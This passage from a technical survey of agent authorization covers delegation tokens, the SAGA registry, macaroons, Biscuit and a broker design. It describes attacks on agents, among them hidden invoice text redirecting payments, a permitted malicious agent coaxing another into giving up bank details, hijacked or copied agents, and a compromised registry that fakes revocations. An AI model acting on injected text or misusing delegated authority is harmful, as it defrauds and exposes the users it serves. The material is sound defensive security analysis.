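South and colleagues suggest that the second agent state its limits in a form that others can check. In their example, a project management agent sends an accounting agent a request for financial data and a plain-English description of what the user has authorized. The accounting agent replies with a structured version that specifies read-only access to the dataset "transactions2025", limited to the total amounts and vendor names. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it.

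This gives an auditor something exact to inspect. But if the first agent gives the approval, a language model is again deciding what the user meant. The accounting agent's system also has to enforce the limits, and South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a third party creates a critical point of failure.

Token Exchange can record a longer chain by placing one "act" entry inside another. If Maria's assistant passed the work to a payment agent, the new token might contain this:

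```json
{
  "scope": "make_payments",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. The standard requires a service to base its access decision on the current actor and the token's main entries, and to treat earlier actors as information only. So the bank must not refuse the payment just because the invoice assistant appears in the chain.

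The format also doesn't require the scope to shrink at each step. Darinor calls this "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". Suppose the assistant had permission only to read balances, while the payment agent normally makes payments. A careful authorization server would refuse to give the payment agent a payment token for this task, but the format doesn't prevent a server from issuing one. The token would then contain a complete and accurate record of how the authority had grown.

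With Token Exchange, a client may request a narrower scope and a server may refuse a broader one, so the protection depends on the policy of each server along the way. Attenuating tokens, by contrast, build the restriction into the token itself.

### How a restriction gets lost between the policy and the token

An agent can get more authority than the user approved, even with only one agent and one careful server. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "send this summary to Alice". The model translates this into a rule covering one document and one recipient, and the user approves it. However, the mail service offers a single scope for sending mail, so the authorization server issues a token with that scope, which lets the assistant send any text to any address. Every signature is valid, but the user's review was of no use because the token doesn't include the restriction they approved.

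Zhou and Zhang argue that restrictions must keep their meaning as they pass from one system to another. If a policy limits disclosure to an approved recipient, that limit has to bind the agents that take over the work and the tools that send the data. This can be put as a condition on the token. Let $P$ be the set of effects that the approved policy allows and $E(c)$ the set of effects that a credential $c$ permits. Then every permitted effect must fall within the policy:

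$$E(c) \subseteq P.$$

In the mail example, $P$ contains one message to one person, while $E(c)$ contains every message that the account could send.

The condition can fail even when the agent behaves perfectly. An assistant might send the summary only to Alice, but with the same token, a prompt injection could have made it send the summary to anyone. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests of access control to examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. A benchmark that counts only harmful actions would give this mail token a perfect score if no attack occurred.

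One remedy is a token that specifies permissions more precisely. Kasselman and colleagues say agents should request only the minimum scopes and "authorization details", OAuth's structured format for permissions, which can include details such as an amount or a payee. But the service has to support that level of detail, and the mail service in the example doesn't.

Another remedy is a second check outside the model. If an enforcement point $g$ permits only the effects in $E(g)$, and the agent can't get around it, it is enough that

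$$E(c) \cap E(g) \subseteq P.$$

A component that holds the mail token and accepts only messages to Alice containing the approved summary would meet this condition. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar system called SUDP. The user approves a standard-form description of an operation, and a custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. The custodian holds the credentials, so the agent never receives the broad token.

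Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which protect a request as it moves through a service's internal systems. A service such as the bank's often consists of many smaller programs that pass a request along. If they pass the access token along too, an attacker who finds it in a log can reuse it for another payment. The bank can instead exchange the access token on arrival for one that works only for this transaction and amount, so a thief inside its systems could not turn 420 euros into 4,200. But the exchange happens after the assistant has sent its order, so the transaction token would protect the payment to the fraudster's account just as well as a legitimate one.

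A lost restriction may also have legal consequences. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, which can make a principal responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorized to perform. They hope that verifiable delegation will reduce the need to judge authority by appearances. But if the token is too broad, the bank could argue that it checked the token and found permission for any payment. Courts have not yet settled how this doctrine applies to AI agents.

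### Where the standards stand after IETF 127

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the OAuth standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which is valid for at most six months. An individual draft has no formal standing or IETF endorsement until a working group adopts it, and even then it may change substantially or never become a standard. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), by Paul Carleton, Nick Steele and colleagues, is one of many individual drafts about agents. It would let a service accept all agents from a platform it trusts, without an administrator registering each one, but it leaves agents that act for a user to other specifications.

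The OpenID Foundation published a white paper in October 2025 which, according to Darinor, recommends that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The paper can influence what companies build, but it is not a specification that a product can conform to.

Kasselman and colleagues give a more detailed proposal for an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). They treat agents as workloads, the industry's term for running pieces of software. Like other workloads, an agent needs a unique identifier and short-lived credentials tied to that identifier by a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys and forbid giving the language model any access to credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The system must also log which agent asked for which action, for whom, and with what result.

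AIMS combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an AIMS co-author argues that the industry has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. The token identifies the user in its "sub" entry and the agent in "client_id", an existing entry for the application that requested the token. These entries distinguish the user from the agent but cannot record a chain of agents. In a chat log from a June meeting (IETF, 2026), Kasselman suggested that the "act" entry might help fill a gap.

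The proposal also doesn't define a policy format or a way to turn a plain-language task into a list of permissions. Someone who follows it exactly can still end up with a general permission to send mail.

AIMS has advanced quickly for a standards proposal. It fits most naturally in the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group. In June, Kasselman told the group that no existing framework brought together all the technologies that agents need, according to the notes of the *WIMSE Interim* (2026). IETF slides from July recorded lively discussion but no call for adoption, because the chairs wanted to finish other documents first. By December, Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) linked to the draft as "draft-ietf-wimse-aims". The IETF reserves names of that form for drafts adopted by working groups, so WIMSE has probably adopted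 it. It would still be a draft, and the July version was intended only for informational status.

Two other proposals are both called AAuth, which has confused even specialists. One is by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 framework. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines separate tokens for the agent, the resource and the authorization, and ties access to a key that the agent holds. A later version has four modes of access. In the simplest, the service decides based on the agent's identity. The others involve two, three or four parties, so that organizations with separate authorization servers can work together.

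Hardt's draft presents AAuth as a complement to OAuth, but in June Hardt told the OAuth working group that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). At the time, AAuth had three deployments and four more were on the way. The individual draft was intended to become a full standard, and it has since become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

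The other AAuth, also an individual draft, is by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White. It would extend OAuth to people who reach an agent by telephone or text message, where they can't log in through a browser. The agent asks for identifying details in conversation and exchanges them for a token with limited scope. Much of the design is meant to prevent a language model from making up a detail and so gaining access to a stranger's account.

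The IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, did not settle on one approach. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session, partly about what a client identifier identifies. The identifier could refer to a piece of software, such as the assistant that thousands of companies use, or to one running copy of it, such as Maria's. If that copy starts a subagent, the bank may also need to know about the subagent, or it may only need to know that the payment is authorized. Another session covered how to trace actions through a series of agents.

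Tracing can reduce users' privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A token that carries the agent's goal and constraints could disclose all of this to an airline, and a stable identifier would let several companies combine what they know about the user. South and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that an OpenID Provider involved in every login can see which services a person's agents use. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the user, or using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder reveal only selected facts. Their design still ties every delegation to the digital identity of the person who granted it. Flanagan argues that this is not always necessary, because a service can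 sometimes verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

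## SAGA, a registry that decides which agents may contact each other

A delegation token helps a bank decide whether to serve Maria's assistant. But other people's agents may also contact the assistant, for example when a supplier's billing agent asks about an unpaid invoice, and something has to decide whether to let them. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives this decision to a central registry called the Provider, which keeps records of users and their agents and applies the rules each user writes for their own agents. Unlike most earlier proposals for governing agents, SAGA came with a working implementation.

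### Registering a person and then an agent

Suppose Tom works for one of Maria's suppliers and runs its billing agent. Before the two agents can communicate, Tom and Maria must both register as users. Each chooses a passphrase, uses an email address as an identifier and generates a pair of signing keys. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for public keys, issues a certificate that links each user's public key to their email address. The Provider opens an account only after asking an outside identity service to confirm that the applicant is a real person. This check prevents agents from registering more agents by themselves and means that a person answers for every agent.

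Tom then registers his agent. He gives it a name, such as "tom@supplier.com:billing_agent", and states its device, internet address and port. He also generates three kinds of keys for it:

- a key pair and certificate for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so that the agent can prove its identity when it connects;
- a long-term access control key pair, which it uses when it contacts other agents;
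- a batch of one-time key pairs, which other agents use when they contact it.

The agent keeps the private key of each pair, and the Provider gets the public key. Tom signs the agent's address and public keys. The Provider checks his signatures, makes sure the name and address are unique, and signs the finished record. The billing agent can later show this signed record as proof of registration.

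### The contact policy

Maria's contact policy lists the agents that may contact her assistant and how many one-time keys each may have. A rule can name one agent or use a pattern. The sample policy in the paper has four rules:

| Agents that the rule covers | One-time keys for each agent |
|---|---|
| Alice's calendar agent at company.com | 15 |
| Any calendar agent at company.com | 10 |
| Any agent at company.com | 25 |
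| Any of Bob's agents at mail.com | 100 |

The most specific matching rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 keys even though a broader rule would give it 25. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys, which is the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A user can also block a particular agent by name.

The Provider keeps a separate count for each pair of agents. An employee of company.com who registered four agents could therefore get four allowances of 25 keys under the third rule, as long as the receiving agent had enough keys left.

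### From a one-time key to an access token

When the billing agent wants to contact Maria's assistant for the first time, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The billing agent asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks Maria's policy and the billing agent's remaining allowance.
2. If both permit it, the Provider sends the assistant's address, certificate and public keys, including a single one-time key, and reduces the allowance by one.
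3. The billing agent checks Maria's signatures on this information. A Provider that substituted another agent's address or keys would fail this check.
4. The two agents open a TLS connection and check each other's certificates.
5. The billing agent sends its own signed record and the one-time key, and the assistant verifies them.
6. Both agents compute the same secret key by a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
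7. The assistant creates an access token, encrypts it with the secret key and sends it to the billing agent.
8. The billing agent attaches the token to each request. The assistant checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token hasn't expired and that the agent hasn't used up its requests.

A Diffie-Hellman exchange lets two parties arrive at a shared secret without ever sending it. Small numbers show how it works. Everyone knows the prime $p = 23$ and the base $g = 5$. The billing agent's private access control key is 3, so its public key is $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$. The assistant's private one-time key is 7, so the public one is $5^7 \bmod 23 = 17$. Each agent raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key:

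$$17^3 \bmod 23 = 14, \qquad 10^7 \bmod 23 = 14.$$

Both get 14, while an eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every exponent. SAGA uses an elliptic-curve version with 256-bit secrets, which are too numerous to try one by one.

The shared number goes through a function that turns it into an encryption key $K$, and the token is

$$\text{token} = \text{Enc}_K(N, T_{\text{issued}}, T_{\text{expire}}, Q_{\max}, PAC_B).$$

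Here $N$ is a random number, the two $T$ values are the times of issue and expiry, $Q_{\max}$ is the maximum number of requests and $PAC_B$ is the billing agent's public access control key. Including $PAC_B$ makes the token sender-constrained, so a thief would also need the billing agent's private keys to use it.

### How long a hijacked agent stays usable

The Provider takes part only in the first two steps. After that the agents communicate directly, so the Provider doesn't have to handle their messages and can't read them. It still learns which agents ask to contact each other, and when.

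The drawback is that the Provider can't cut off a conversation that has already started. Suppose an attacker takes over Tom's billing agent while it holds a token with a lifetime of $L$ and a limit of $Q_{\max}$ requests. If the attacker sends $r$ requests per minute, the token works for

$$\min\left(L, \frac{Q_{\max}}{r}\right)$$

minutes. With a lifetime of 60 minutes and a limit of 10 requests, an attacker who sends one request a minute uses up the token in 10 minutes. One who sends a request every 10 minutes can continue for the full hour but gets only 6 requests.

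The attacker can then ask the Provider for another one-time key. If the agent has an allowance of 15 keys, it can send Maria's assistant 150 more requests, which takes two and a half hours at one a minute. The attacker could also spread them over weeks, because the protocol sets no expiry date for the keys. The allowance limits the number of requests, but the attack ends early only if Tom or Maria notices it and stops it.

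If Maria blocks the billing agent, it can't get new keys, but its current token may still work for up to 10 requests or an hour. Syros and colleagues write that removing an agent from the contact list also ends its token. However, the check in step 8 doesn't look at the list, so the assistant would have to discard its stored copy of the token. If Tom instead deactivates the agent while it holds unused tokens for 40 customers, the attacker may still be able to make 400 requests.

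A limit of one request per token would nearly close this gap, at the price of a trip to the Provider for every message. The paper models the added time for $m$ requests as

$$c(m) = (RTT + t_{\text{crypto}}) \cdot \left\lceil \frac{m}{Q_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

where $RTT$ is the time for a message to reach the Provider and the reply to return, and $t_{\text{crypto}}$ is the computing time, which the team measured at 7 milliseconds. If the round trip takes 93 milliseconds, each new token costs a tenth of a second. A hundred requests then take 10 extra seconds with a limit of one, 1 second with a limit of 10, and a tenth of a second with a limit of 100.

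### Overhead in three office tasks

Syros and colleagues tested pairs of agents on three tasks, and the agents completed all of them. The agents had working email, calendar and document tools filled with invented data. For the timings, the team simulated having one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, using network delays that others had measured between these regions. They used 10 requests per token.

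| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Time added by SAGA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Submit a joint expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Write a blog post together | Qwen-2.5 72B | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

The percentages are small mainly because the models were slow. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) repeated the tasks with newer models and a Provider spread over two sites. GPT-5.4-mini and the network needed only 8.9 seconds to schedule the meeting, and SAGA added 3.6%, or 0.323 seconds, which is still easy to tolerate.

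In slides for the NDSS security conference, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that a Provider split over seven database groups could serve about 270 million agents. That figure appears to be based on tokens that last 24 hours. If each agent renews one token a day, 270 million agents make about 187,500 requests a minute, which is within the reported throughput of 100,000 to 200,000. With tokens that last an hour, the same Provider could serve only about 11 million agents, so an operator who wants short-lived tokens has to pay for more hardware.

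### The attackers that SAGA considers

The security analysis assumes that an attacker can register malicious agents, take over honest ones, make an agent copy itself, share one agent's keys with another, or try to create many identities. The team implemented eight attacks based on these abilities, and SAGA blocked seven. The receiving agent rejected attackers that had no valid certificate, had no token or an expired one, used another agent's token, or presented another agent's registration record as their own. The Provider rejected an agent that the contact policy didn't allow and one that tried to register copies of itself.

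In the eighth attack, a malicious agent that the policy permits uses its own valid token. SAGA accepts the connection and only limits how long it lasts. The slides list this among eight attacks "successfully mitigated", which is fair only if an attack that can do damage until the time limit counts as mitigated. A copy of an agent also passes every check if it has all the original's keys, because the protocol authenticates keys and can't identify the program using them.

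The team also checked the protocol with Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs for analysing cryptographic protocols. These checks proved that attackers on the network can't impersonate agents or read their messages, as long as the cryptography isn't broken.

These results rest on several assumptions. Attackers must not have a user's login details, since anyone with Tom's passphrase and signing key could register agents in his name. Every agent needs a public internet address that others can reach directly, but home routers and company firewalls usually block direct connections to personal devices, where Syros and colleagues intended the agents to run. The Provider may try to learn from the data it sees, but it must follow the protocol and keep its records safe.

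### Attacks from a compromised Provider

Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, dropped the assumption that the Provider is honest. They split the Provider into three parts: a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that applies the contact policies, and a database. They carried out 16 attacks from compromised parts, with seven from the protocol manager, seven from the database, and two from the access control engine.

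Some attacks gave access to agents that should have had none. A compromised access control engine approved requests regardless of the policy. A compromised protocol manager gave a malicious agent all of the victim's one-time keys, which let the agent start new sessions later without asking the Provider again. The protocol manager could also skip the identity check and admit an untraceable user. When a user revoked an agent, the protocol manager could discard the request and report success, so the user would believe the agent was gone.

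The signatures in SAGA don't prevent this. Maria signs her assistant's address and keys, but not the contact policy. When the billing agent presents a valid one-time key, the assistant takes it as evidence that the Provider has checked the policy.

Other attacks locked honest users out by altering their passwords or deleting their agents' keys, and two stole personal data. The database stores only a hash of each passphrase, but users send the passphrase itself when they log in, so a compromised protocol manager could copy it.

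### Preventing these attacks or only detecting them

An operator can already run several copies of the Provider so that it survives a crash. With ordinary replication, $2f+1$ copies tolerate $f$ failures, so three copies tolerate one. But this assumes that a faulty copy stops working rather than sending false answers. Byzantine fault-tolerant methods give correct results even when some copies behave maliciously. They need $3f+1$ copies, or four to tolerate one malicious copy, and the copies must exchange many more messages to agree on each change.

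Laws and colleagues compare full Byzantine replication with three cheaper designs:

| Design | Performance compared with ordinary SAGA | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication of the whole Provider | About 1% of the throughput | Prevents false decisions and blocked requests while at most $f$ copies are malicious |
| Monitoring by the cloud operator | About 95% of the throughput | Detects discrepancies after a short delay |
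| Auditing by users | About 85% of the throughput | Detects misbehaviour that the test requests happen to trigger |
| Hybrid | As little as twice the average latency | Prevents attacks on selected agents and detects them for others |

The 1% figure is for the most common request, permission to contact an agent. The test behind it replicated only the database, which Laws and colleagues say accounts for most of the overhead. An operator would have to replicate the protocol manager and the access control engine in the same way to prevent attacks from them, and no ready-made software exists for that. An individual user would notice the slowdown less than the operator would, because the Provider's share of the meeting task rose from 0.3 to about 2.5 seconds.

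Monitoring compares a log of the requests and responses between the Provider and its users with a log of changes to the database. If Maria blocks an agent and the Provider reports success, the monitor checks that the matching change appears within a short window, which was 100 milliseconds in the test. It also recomputes each access decision from the policy. In the test, it found every attack that the team injected. However, the team attacked only from the controller, the part of the Provider that handles requests and access decisions, and did not include the skipped identity check. The operator must be able to trust the logs and the monitor.

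Users can run audits without the operator's help. An auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, revokes an agent and then tries to reach it, and tests one pair of agents that should be able to communicate and one pair that shouldn't. If the auditor makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds, the Provider cheats on a fraction $\alpha$ of requests, and a check detects cheating with probability $q$, the expected time to detection is

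$$\frac{\delta}{1 - (1 - \alpha q)^m}.$$

With four checks every 15 seconds and perfect detection, a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests is caught after about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats on one request in a thousand after about 63 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. An attacker who only wants to reach Maria's assistant can behave honestly towards every other agent, including her test agents, and the audit would not detect it.

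After detecting an attack, the operator can reinstall the compromised part from a clean copy, but that doesn't take back data the intruder has already obtained.

The hybrid divides users and agents among several Providers. Sensitive agents go on a Provider with Byzantine replication, and the rest go on Providers with ordinary replication, with or without monitoring. The doubled latency is an average over ten Providers, only one of which used Byzantine replication. Agents on that Provider still wait about two and a half seconds.

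None of the four designs stops a compromised Provider from copying personal data. Byzantine replication may even make theft easier, because it adds another copy of the database to break into.

### Google's A2A protocol and other registries

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a common protocol for sending tasks between agents. Ghumare dates version 1.0 to March 2026 in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, listing its skills, its endpoints and the kinds of login it accepts. Another agent reads the card and connects directly.

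Syros and colleagues criticised A2A in 2025 for having no way to enforce contact policies. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the newer version of A2A requires an authorization check on every operation. However, each receiving agent's server makes that check, using whatever rules its operator has written. In SAGA, the Provider decides first, and an agent it refuses doesn't get the other agent's address.

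A2A cards can now carry signatures. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. A2A has no standard registry, so companies have to build or buy their own. SAGA can work with A2A by carrying its messages inside SAGA's own protected connections.

Other groups are working on registries too. A 2026 IETF draft surveys ways for agents to find each other, including the internet's domain name system, published cards and central directories. The Linux Foundation now hosts the Agent Name Service, a scheme for agent identity and discovery. AGNTCY's directory spreads its records over many computers so that it needs no central authority, but Laws and colleagues note that its design doesn't account for some of those computers being compromised.

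### What permission to make contact leaves undecided

Laws and colleagues include a conversation in which a malicious agent, Mallory, asks Bob's agent for the costs of a conference trip so that it can submit a joint expense report. It also asks for Bob's email address and, "for reimbursement", his bank account number. Bob's agent sends all of it. Mallory has permission to make contact and doesn't need to forge anything.

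Syros and colleagues describe the token as limited to a specific task, but none of its five entries describes a task, and the receiving agent checks only the holder, the expiry time and the request count. Bob could have blocked Mallory or allowed fewer messages, but he couldn't write a contact rule that let Mallory ask about expenses and not bank details. The slides list prompt injection as something SAGA doesn't try to prevent, and this request was not disguised.

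Maria's assistant faces a similar problem if Tom's billing agent tells it that the supplier has a new bank account. SAGA helps because a stranger would need Tom's agent's keys to send that message under his name, and Maria would know whom to hold responsible. But the message would still pass SAGA's checks if someone had hijacked the agent, or if Tom had no right to change the supplier's payment details. As with the forged approvals between agents described earlier, a permitted sender can still make a false claim about its authority.

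The registration also identifies the agent's owner, who may not be the person making the request. If Tom's agent serves fifty colleagues, all their requests arrive under his name. If Maria's assistant receives one of these requests and passes it to a payment agent, SAGA checks only whether the assistant may contact that agent. The new token contains neither Tom's name nor any limit that Maria set, and such limits need a different kind of token. A2A also doesn't carry the identity of the person making the request, as engineers at the data company Eon found in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.

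A2A at least gives an agent a standard way to pause a task, mark it as needing authorization and explain what it needs, though Ghumare notes that marking the task does not itself grant authorization. A program outside the model could have held any message to another user's agent that contained Bob's account number until he approved it. SAGA's Provider could not do this because it never sees the messages.

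## Tokens whose permissions can only shrink when passed on

When Maria's assistant delegates a payment to a second agent, an attenuating token carries the limits that Maria set. Neither SAGA's token nor an ordinary OAuth token has to include those limits.

The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper on sharing access to cloud services.

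### How a macaroon works

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats in the paper) and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a message. Nobody without the key can compute the right value for a new message or work out the key from the value.

The bank chooses a secret root key $k$ and an identifier $id$, and computes the first signature:

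$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, id).$$

To add a restriction $c_{i+1}$, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

$$s_{i+1} = \text{HMAC}(s_i, c_{i+1}).$$

The new token contains the longer list and only the new signature. Suppose the bank gives Maria a macaroon for payments from the company's account, and she and the assistant each add a restriction:

| Holder | Restrictions in the token | Signature |
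|---|---|---|
| Maria | None | $s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, id)$ |
| Assistant | $c_1$: amount at most 500 euros | $s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$ |
| Payment agent | $c_1$, and $c_2$: payee is the account on the invoice | $s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$ |

The payment agent sends the bank its order along with $id$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$. The bank looks up $k$, recomputes the chain and compares the result with $s_2$. It then checks the order against both restrictions. Maria and the assistant didn't need to contact the bank to narrow the token, whereas Token Exchange requires a request to the authorization server each time.

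To remove $c_2$, the payment agent would have to present $id$ and $c_1$ with the signature $s_1$. But it only received $s_2$, which was computed using $s_1$ as the HMAC key, so it would have to reverse HMAC or guess $s_1$, a value of, for example, 128 bits. Changing the text of $c_2$ fails for the same reason. The agent can add "amount at most 5,000 euros", but this has no effect because every restriction must hold.

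The assistant still has $s_1$, though. Macaroons are bearer tokens, so if the payment agent finds the assistant's token in a shared log, it can use that one and ignore $c_2$.

It also matters who writes each restriction. If hidden text in the invoice deceives the assistant, the assistant will put the fraudster's account in $c_2$, and the bank will find that the order satisfies both restrictions. To prevent this, Maria's own software would have to limit payees to known suppliers before the assistant gets the token.

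A restriction can also require evidence from another service, so Maria's software could require the company's accounting system to confirm the payee. The restriction would then contain a fresh key, encrypted once for the accounting system and once for the bank. After checking the payee, the accounting system uses this key to make a second macaroon, which it can limit to that account and to a few seconds. The bank accepts the order if both macaroons are valid, and it needs no prior relationship with the accounting system.

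### Biscuit and tokens that anyone can check

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can make a new macaroon without restrictions. This arrangement is fine when the bank checks its own tokens. If agents at several companies had to check them, each company would need the key and could forge tokens.

Biscuit, a newer token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. Each block of restrictions includes a public key for the next block, and the holder receives the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder generates another key pair, signs a new block with the old private key, and passes on only the new private key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify the chain but can't forge it. A recipient can't drop the last block because using the shortened token would require a private key that the previous holder kept.

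Biscuit specifies permissions as small logical rules, such as "the tool is search or browse". *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds a way to look up an agent's public key and standard places to put the token in MCP and A2A messages. In one example, an orchestrator may use any tool, spend up to 5 dollars and allow up to three delegations. It gives a research agent search and browsing with a budget of 50 cents, and the research agent gives a temporary helper only search, with a budget of 10 cents. Every delegation must state its purpose.

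Verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task of about 2.7 seconds. It also rejected all 600 attack attempts, which were six attacks repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules about the number of delegations and the stated purpose, and ordinary tokens don't have such rules.

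Prakash acknowledges that the protocol doesn't prevent misuse within the granted scope or the replay of a copied token before it expires. The budget is a ceiling, but the verifier keeps no running total, so the helper could spend its 10 cents repeatedly unless other software keeps count.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a delegated token must have the same action and resource as its parent, no larger call budget, no later expiry time, and fewer remaining delegations, so every chain of delegations must end. The signature protects these fixed limits, while a gateway counts the remaining calls and checks whether somebody has revoked the token.

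These tokens do not correct an original grant that is too broad. CAPMAS, a design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions by how well their meaning matches the task, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. The selection may depend on a language model, and if the model picks the wrong scope, the macaroon will still enforce it.

### A broker for agents that attackers may control

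Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A well-governed system should still keep the agent within the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it. They derive eight requirements:

1. Every agent's authority traces back cryptographically to a person's grant.
2. Each delegation can only narrow the permissions.
3. A token works only for the workload that received it.
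4. Tokens expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
6. Revocations reach the enforcement points promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation chain.
8. Infrastructure outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

They consider the eighth requirement the most important, because a model that controls access will grant it if hijacked. They also reviewed nine existing standards and token formats, including Token Exchange, macaroons and Biscuit, and judged that none meets all eight requirements alone.

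Their solution is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. Each agent has a workload identity in the style of SPIFFE, a standard for giving running software its own cryptographic credentials. For Maria's payment, the broker would work like this:

1. Maria logs in, and the broker issues a token for the permissions she grants, bound to the assistant's workload identity.
2. The assistant asks the broker for a narrower token for the payment agent. The broker checks that the assistant is the workload named in the old token, then issues a short-lived one bound to the payment agent.
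3. The payment agent sends its tool call to the broker with this token.
4. The broker checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, the workload identity and the restrictions. It records the delegation chain and either allows or blocks the call.

No language model takes part in the fourth step. The tokens use HMAC, as macaroons do, but agents can't narrow them on their own because only the broker has the key. This requires an extra request for each delegation, but it lets the broker track every delegation and bind each new token to its recipient.

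### What common agent frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi compared their requirements with MCP and three frameworks for building agents. The methods differed:

| System | Method | What it provides by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent | None of the eight requirements |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None of the eight requirements |
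| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None of the eight requirements |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Short-lived tokens and partial support for several other requirements, but no narrowing at each delegation |

Only the LangGraph result comes from an experiment. The experiment used a scripted agent, which was reasonable because the aim was to test whether the framework would stop an unauthorized call. LangGraph did not stop it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* independently found the same gap in LangGraph. These frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems, and developers can add their own checks.

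MCP does better because each token specifies which server should accept it, so a thief can't use it at another server. However, the paper's exact MCP scores are unreliable because its two tables covering MCP are inconsistent. In one, MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for audit. In the other, it gets partial credit for audit but none for rotation or revocation.

### How much the broker's results establish

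Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a "default" system they wrote, in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do with it. The default system failed against a confused deputy attack, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent, all of which the broker blocked.

The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, including forging a token, removing or widening a restriction, delegating someone else's token, and using a token derived from a revoked one. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but any correct HMAC check would do the same, so this test mainly rules out programming mistakes.

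In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 under the default system but only 1.5 on average under the broker. Both numbers follow from the setup, because the default token permits everything and the average delegated task covered 1.5 combinations. According to the paper, the more important finding is that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the size of the system. But a real deployment gets this benefit only if somebody defines the tasks that narrowly.

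Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token took 5.4. These times don't include network delay. Prakash measured 0.3 milliseconds for a plain tool call over HTTP on a single machine, more than 100 times as long as one of the broker's decisions. Even with a network call, the delay would be small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. They tested a separate prototype of about 160 lines and have not released its code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. LLM Shield uses a different identity and policy system, and the results don't measure how well LLM Shield works. The prototype has not run with a live model or inside any of the frameworks.

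In another test, binding tokens to workloads didn't stop an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity from using a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed that attackers can't present that identity, but someone who takes over the machine an agent runs on may well obtain both the identity and the token.

The binding also doesn't determine which token an agent should use when it holds several. Suppose the payment agent works for both Maria and the payroll department and holds a token from each. Text hidden in Maria's invoice could lead it to make a payment that only the payroll token allows. The broker would approve the payment, because the token is valid and belongs to this agent. Gallo calls this authority mixing. He proposes requiring evidence that each step continues the request that caused it, and letting the step use only authority from that chain. His paper defines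 this condition but leaves the cryptographic construction to a companion system.

Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy attack as "blocked", but a token blocks it only when the attacker's request exceeds what the token permits. A token for any payment up to 500 euros would still allow a fraudulent payment within that limit.

### Blocking dangerous combinations of permitted actions

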